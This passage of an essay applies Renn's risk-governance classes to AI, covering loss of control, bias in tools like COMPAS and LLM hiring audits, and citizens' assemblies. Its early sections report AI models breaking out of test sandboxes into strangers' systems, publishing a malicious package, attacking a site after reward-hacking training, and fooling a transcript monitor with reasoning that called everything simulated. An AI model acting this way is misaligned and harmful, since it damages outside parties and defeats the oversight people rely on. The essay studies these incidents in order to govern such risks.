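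The measurements may be wrong in either direction. The simulated rates are probably too high, because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when their written reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the situation was simulated. Nobody knows how well these results carry over to the real world. Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they extrapolate from rats to people.

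Lack of knowledge is the component that matters most for future systems. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. But Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, good behaviour in the situations developers have tested is weak evidence of how a model will behave in others.

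Some evidence counts against precaution. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. So alignment training can generalise well when somebody has already identified the fault and built a test for it, but the fear about loss of control mostly concerns faults that nobody has identified.

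In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. As with the crops, an optimist could accept all his observations about existing systems and still reject his worry about future ones. Further tests of today's models would therefore settle less of the dispute than either side might hope.

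### Ignorance, and a new definition of risk

Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy and one of Renn's co-authors in 2004, separates ignorance from uncertainty in his own work. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but not how likely it is, while under ignorance they don't know all the possible outcomes. Stirling objects that institutions tend to treat both as calculable risks.

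The 2004 paper includes ignorance under uncertainty, alongside lack of knowledge, but Renn and colleagues add that research cannot resolve ignorance even in principle. That claim is a little too strong, since research sometimes finds an outcome nobody had imagined, although researchers can't deliberately look for one.

Regulators can prepare for a listed danger with a specific test or barrier. They need general protection against unlisted dangers, so Renn and colleagues ask how flexible, reversible and diverse the policy options are. Before 2026, Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The company has now added such a test. This gap has moved from ignorance to uncertainty, and the company expects that others remain.

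Renn later redefined risk. In 2009 he and the Norwegian risk analyst Terje Aven defined it as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something people value. The definition no longer includes probability, which is one way of expressing uncertainty and is only as good as the knowledge behind it. On this view every risk involves uncertainty, so complex and uncertain risks differ only in degree.

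For AI, this improves on the 2004 model, which rules out risk assessment techniques whenever a product is unprecedented or the available models and data are inadequate. Frontier AI would nearly always fail that screening. Under Aven and Renn's definition, an expert can still give an estimate of 5% if she also explains how little supports it.

### Pythia or Pandora?

Loss of control could mean some deleted records or the permanent end of human control over events. Because the size of the damage is as unclear as its probability, the risk doesn't fit the Cyclops class. That leaves Pythia and Pandora, the two classes that call for precaution. Scientists have shown a causal link to the harm for Pythia risks, but the link is only plausible for Pandora risks, which have widespread and irreversible effects.

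The 2026 incidents put the smaller harms in the Pythia class. Models have now broken into real systems against their developer's intentions, and an experiment suggests that one cause is training that encourages reward hacking, which means gaming a task's score instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged this. The resulting model carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so in any run.

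A permanent, worldwide loss of control is still a Pandora risk. It would require AI systems that persistently resist correction, which none of the four incidents shows. It seems better to classify break-ins and permanent loss of control separately. Otherwise, supporters of precaution can present a break-in as proof of a coming catastrophe, and their opponents can cite the lack of a catastrophe as a reason to ignore break-ins.

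Because the probability of a Pandora risk is unknown, priorities have to be set some other way. Renn and colleagues tested a "Pandora filter" on chemicals, based on how far a molecule typically travels before it breaks down and how long it lasts. A range above 8,600 kilometres or a half-life above 50 days counted as high, and the filter flagged any chemical that scored high on one property and at least medium on the other. Together with a second filter for build-up in living organisms, it flagged all the chemicals in the sample that the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm agreements cover, and none of 35 common industrial chemicals.

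The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had chosen the cut-offs using the same chemicals. But the idea also applies to AI, where the matching properties might be how easily a system can copy itself to other computers and how hard it would be to find and delete every copy. Engineers could test both without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though they would have to set the cut-offs by judgement, since there are no past AI disasters to calibrate them against.

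### Precautionary measures in practice

Containment is the first of Renn's instruments. Containment in space means isolating a system from the internet and from anything it could damage, and the incidents show how much this depends on correct configuration. Containment in time means staged release, where a developer first gives a model to a few users and widens access as evidence comes in. Staged release only helps if the early users do the sort of work in which the model fails. The final stage is also hard to reverse if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

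The second is monitoring. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block attempts to break out of a restricted environment, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

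A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

Outside evaluators can look for what a developer has missed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is investigating the four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The US government seeks access for its testers to leading developers' models before release, which serves a similar purpose. Anthropic's own pre-release tests missed the problem, so a second team would help most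 by using different tests.

Klinke and Renn recommend substitutes mainly for Pandora risks. A company can replace a model with one that behaves better, or with a narrower tool that doesn't act on its own. In a simulation that tempted models to leave their restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Liability works for limited harms such as the break-in at the security company, but, as with misuse, no developer could pay for the worst case.

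In precautionary appraisal, Renn and colleagues also shift the burden of persuasion to the people who want to introduce a technology. A developer would have to convince others that it can control a new model, whereas today critics often have to show that it can't.

### Too much and too little protection

The incidents illustrate the drawbacks of both too much precaution and too little. Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents on which it tested them. The company doesn't use the filters in hacking tests because they flag too much and would keep testers from learning what a model can do. But without the filters, the models reached strangers' computers when the tests' isolation failed.

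Renn and colleagues accept that spending on precaution may go beyond the point where an economist would stop, because the harm may be irreversible. Their appraisal also considers an uncertain technology's benefits and the alternatives to it, and can end in approval rather than a ban. They want the main stakeholders to agree on how much extra safety to pay for in order to avoid a possible catastrophe.

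AI developers currently make much of this decision themselves. A round table in Renn's sense would also include the businesses that rely on AI models and the people who bear the risk. The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had no say in how carefully Anthropic and Irregular isolated their tests. Negotiations can take longer than the interval between two models, but stakeholders could get round this by agreeing in advance on a margin for all models above a certain level of capability.

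### Critics who also start from uncertainty

Bareis and colleagues agree that the usual formula of loss times probability works badly for existential risks, but draw a different conclusion. In 81 peer-reviewed papers, they found bold claims with little support, including speculative growth models and calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Many papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience, and few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Because nobody can prove or disprove such forecasts, Bareis and colleagues recommend shifting attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is embedded in society today.

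This is a strong objection to arguments that start from a machine becoming conscious. It is weaker against the evidence from 2026, because Mythos 5 did not need to be conscious to publish a malicious package. The review could not cover that evidence because its search dates from September 2024. The recommendation still fits the evidence well, since the incidents resulted from a contractor's faulty setup and a developer that was slow to notice. Regulators who followed it would end up with many of the same containment and monitoring rules.

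Howell (2024) challenges precaution more directly in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. She argues that generative AI is too changeable, and the society around it too complex, for anyone to foresee all the harms, so rules based on risk management can't prevent them all. Renn's reasoning is similar up to this point. But Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and recommends rules for specific uses, compensation for victims, and insurance, so that regulation does not discourage innovation and competition.

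Howell's approach suits the Pythia part of the problem, because the companies that the Claude models broke into can repair their systems and claim damages, and other developers can learn from the mistake. It does not suit the Pandora part, where the first serious error might be impossible to undo or compensate for. The choice between Howell and Renn therefore depends on how plausible an irreversible loss of control is, which is what experts disagree about most.

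## The case for public deliberation: bias

Better evidence could narrow many disagreements about misuse and loss of control. It would do less to settle disputes about bias, because people can agree on exactly how an AI system treats two groups and still disagree about whether the treatment is fair. Renn calls this ambiguity, and it is the strongest reason to let the public deliberate about some AI risks.

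### Two kinds of fairness in conflict

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the ratings were equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group reoffended.

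Both findings can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they are connected through four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders who received a high-risk rating.
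- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who received a high-risk rating.

The connection is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

The formula follows from counting high-risk ratings. Multiplying p by the true positive rate gives the correct high-risk ratings as a share of the group. For each correct rating there are, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings' share of the group by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

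Suppose a tool has a PPV and a true positive rate of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| High-risk ratings that were correct | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

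A person who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. The developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% to match group A's, but 150 of group B's non-reoffenders would then get a high-risk rating, and only 57% of the group's high-risk ratings would be correct. A high-risk rating would therefore imply a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

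Everyone can accept these numbers and still disagree about which kind of equality matters. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to want equal false positive rates, while a judge has reason to want a rating that means the same for every defendant. People also disagree about how to weigh missing a reoffender against wrongly rating someone high-risk. Chouldechova reports estimates that put the cost of the first error at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of the second.

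Part of the dispute is still factual. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. These figures count only recorded offences, so they exaggerate the difference if the police watch Black people more closely. Better data might shrink the gap, and if the two rates were equal, the conflict would disappear. The dispute also depends on how the score is used, because a wrong high-risk rating harms a defendant if it leads to a longer sentence but may benefit one who gets extra support.

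### What an audit can measure

Some kinds of bias are easy to measure. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models as hiring managers for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. The researchers wrote pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. Each model judged more than 24,000 pairs, deciding whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

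GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points, and these gaps remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The other six showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women by up to 5.8 points.

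The trend since 2023 rests on a single early model, and real hiring software does more than answer yes or no to a short profile. The audit also measures only one kind of fairness, equal treatment of identical applications. It cannot show whether applicants' real work histories differ because of earlier discrimination.

Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair. Many people would agree, but others might defend a small advantage for Black applicants as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. Testing more pairs of applications would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether such an advantage is fair.

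### Why developers cannot decide alone

In his chapter of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy volume by Ammon and colleagues, the statistician Jonas Peters explains that hiding race and sex from a system doesn't prevent bias, because other information can reveal them. Hair length and physical strength, for example, both correlate with sex. An employer may reasonably consider strength for a job that involves replacing heavy parts, because it affects how well somebody does the work, but should ignore hair length, which doesn't.

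For Peters, fairness therefore depends partly on cause and effect, but he would also exclude some real causes. Even if parents' education affects how well a person does a job, he thinks an employer shouldn't consider it, because applicants cannot change it.

These two tests raise different kinds of question. A bank might argue that it should consider addresses because neighbours influence whether people repay their loans. That is a factual claim, but randomised studies that could test it are often unavailable. Which characteristics count as changeable depends on the context, and Peters expects the answers to shift over time. The right standard also depends on what the system is used for. In medical diagnosis, he would have developers collect data from all parts of the population rather than impose fairness constraints that reduce accuracy.

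Peters concludes that technical developers alone cannot decide whether a system discriminates. He wants a wider team with knowledge of the field to judge each case. Because that team may have conflicts of interest, outsiders should check its work and have access to the algorithms and training data on request.

This answers the factual questions well, but it doesn't reach the top level of Renn's escalator, where the public takes part. The rule about parents' education is a judgement about what people deserve, and a wider team of specialists has no special authority to make that judgement.

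### Budish's argument against relying on numbers

In *AI's Risky Business* (2021), Ryan Budish, formerly of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argues more broadly that AI governance should not depend on quantified risk. He found that nearly a third of some of the most important sets of AI principles relied on managing risk, but none adequately explained how to measure it when much is uncertain. Regulators can try to calculate risk, or they can combine scientific evidence with deliberation about values. Their choice affects which harms they consider and which experts they listen to.

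Calculation rests on two beliefs that Budish rejects. The first is that science can quantify almost every risk. Against this he cites Renn, Klinke and van Asselt, who hold that probability and effects alone are not enough. The second is that experts can assess a risk without making political judgements. His example is a trade dispute over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A World Trade Organization panel held that risk assessment was purely scientific. The appeal body still found the ban improper, but said an assessment should cover risk "in human societies as they actually exist".

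Budish expects AI developers and regulators to end up relying on numbers anyway, because programmers need definite instructions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has listed 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and a programmer will want to know which one to use. Budish says that picking one provides an "illusion of certainty".

This part of the argument still applies to language models, even though it looks dated now that a developer can tell a model in ordinary words to treat applicants fairly. The model's decisions will still satisfy some definitions of fairness and violate others, possibly without anyone having chosen which. The developer therefore has even more need to decide explicitly what fairness means.

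Budish goes too far in treating the 21 definitions of fairness as mutually exclusive. Chouldechova's result shows that some of them conflict only when base rates differ. Budish also fails to separate uncertainty from disagreement about values, as Renn does. Rapid change and effects that vary from place to place mainly create uncertainty, for which Renn would recommend precaution. Only the disagreements about fairness and other values clearly call for public deliberation.

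Budish concedes that deliberation is slow, that its reasons can be hard to follow, and that countries may reach different standards or use public concern as cover for protecting their own industries. He accepts some inconsistency if the process is fair. That is reasonable for questions of value, on which democracies already differ, but less so for questions of fact, since a tool's false positive rate on a given set of data is the same whoever calculates it.

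### Why bias does not fit the Medusa class

For bias in hiring systems, Klinke and Renn's decision tree leads towards the Medusa class. No single hiring decision is a catastrophe, the harm is immediate, auditors can estimate how often a system treats applicants differently, and a rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere. A regulator looking at a gap of two percentage points might also conclude that the public reacts more strongly than the measured risk would suggest.

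But experts consider the harm from Medusa risks slight, and that description does not fit measured discrimination well. If an employer used a model with a gap of 2.12 percentage points to screen a million applications from the disadvantaged group, those applicants would receive about 21,000 fewer interviews than if the model selected them at the other group's rate. An average over all applicants would partly hide this loss.

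The criterion "violation of equity" fits much better. The employer saves time, while the harm falls on the people the system wrongly rejects. But none of the five questions in the tree is about equity, so a regulator who relies on the tree can miss what makes bias objectionable.

The Medusa class can also be criticised for treating public concern as a misperception. Klinke and Renn partly address this by including potential of mobilisation among their nine criteria and recommending discourse for Medusa risks, but the aim of that discourse is to build confidence.

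Amsterdam's Smart Check algorithm scored welfare applications for the risk of fraud, using records such as addresses, family composition and income. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes how the city revised the algorithm after tests revealed bias. Some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. A campaign to build confidence after the revision would have reassured people about a system that was still biased.

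Reassurance may not work in any case. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of them. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems. It therefore seems better to start from the escalator and treat bias as an ambiguous risk, because this involves the public without assuming that they are mistaken.

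### Two citizens' assemblies

Snohomish County in Washington state held an assembly on how its local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends. They discussed bias, transparency, accuracy, the environmental footprint of data centres, and how AI could make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

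In French-speaking Switzerland, the AI centre of the technical university EPFL organised a similar assembly. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses for recruitment, balanced by age group and sex, according to the EPFL AI Center's 2025 report. The minimum age was 16. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the final report combines a survey of 734 residents with the work of 40 randomly selected citizens. Their 20 proposals focus on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

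There is more evidence that these assemblies reach agreement than that they influence policy. The Swiss organisers offer the proposals as a "compass" for policymakers, who are free to ignore them. In Snohomish, county officials joined a public discussion of the results in November 2026, but its announced subject was the assembly's recommendations and process, not new county rules. Interest is still growing. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

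### Coglianese's six weaknesses

Klinke and Renn's 2002 paper discusses six weaknesses of consensus-seeking listed by Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation. Groups tend to choose questions they can agree on over more important ones, write vague rules, and settle for the lowest common denominator. The process also takes time and money, raises unrealistic expectations, and creates new conflicts, for instance over who gets to take part.

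The Swiss proposals illustrate the first three dangers. Few people oppose privacy, transparency or human control in principle, and these principles can't be used to decide which error rate the developer of a tool like COMPAS should equalise. In Snohomish, more than 15 proposals failed. If those were the contentious ones, the assembly may have avoided the disagreements that most needed discussion.

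Time is less of a problem. The Snohomish assembly took more than 1,000 hours of collective work, or roughly 25 hours per person, and a decision about whether equal false positive rates matter more than equal PPV will still apply when developers release new models. Expectations are harder to manage, because people who give up three weekends will want to know what happened to their recommendations. The government should therefore promise in advance to answer each one.

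Random selection avoids disputes over who gets a seat but can leave out the people most affected. If one resident in 20 belongs to an affected group, a random panel of 40 would include two of them on average, and about one panel in eight would include none. Organisers could reserve places for members of the group or hear them as witnesses. Minorities also need the courts, because a panel drawn mostly from the majority could approve a rule that harms them. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a US federal judge allowed class-action claims that Workday's hiring software had discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

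Klinke and Renn reply to Coglianese that factual and value questions need separate forums. For bias, experts would measure the gaps and work out which combinations of error rates are possible, and citizens would choose among them. The citizens could decide by majority vote and publish the minority's reasons, which would reduce the pressure to be vague. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* recommends a similar division of labour. It argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility, but are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

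Amsterdam's council came close to this arrangement. According to openresearch.amsterdam, two parties requested a technical session on how Smart Check worked. The session included a discussion of how to determine bias. The following month, council members agreed with the responsible alderman's decision to stop the project.

The separation can't be complete, as Budish's argument implies. Before anyone can calculate a false positive rate, somebody has to decide which groups to compare and whether an arrest counts as reoffending. If experts make those decisions alone, they settle part of the value question before citizens deliberate. Budish points to Danish consensus conferences, in which a lay panel questions an expert panel and each learns from the other. A panel on bias could meet once to choose the comparisons and again, after seeing the results, to decide which inequalities are acceptable.
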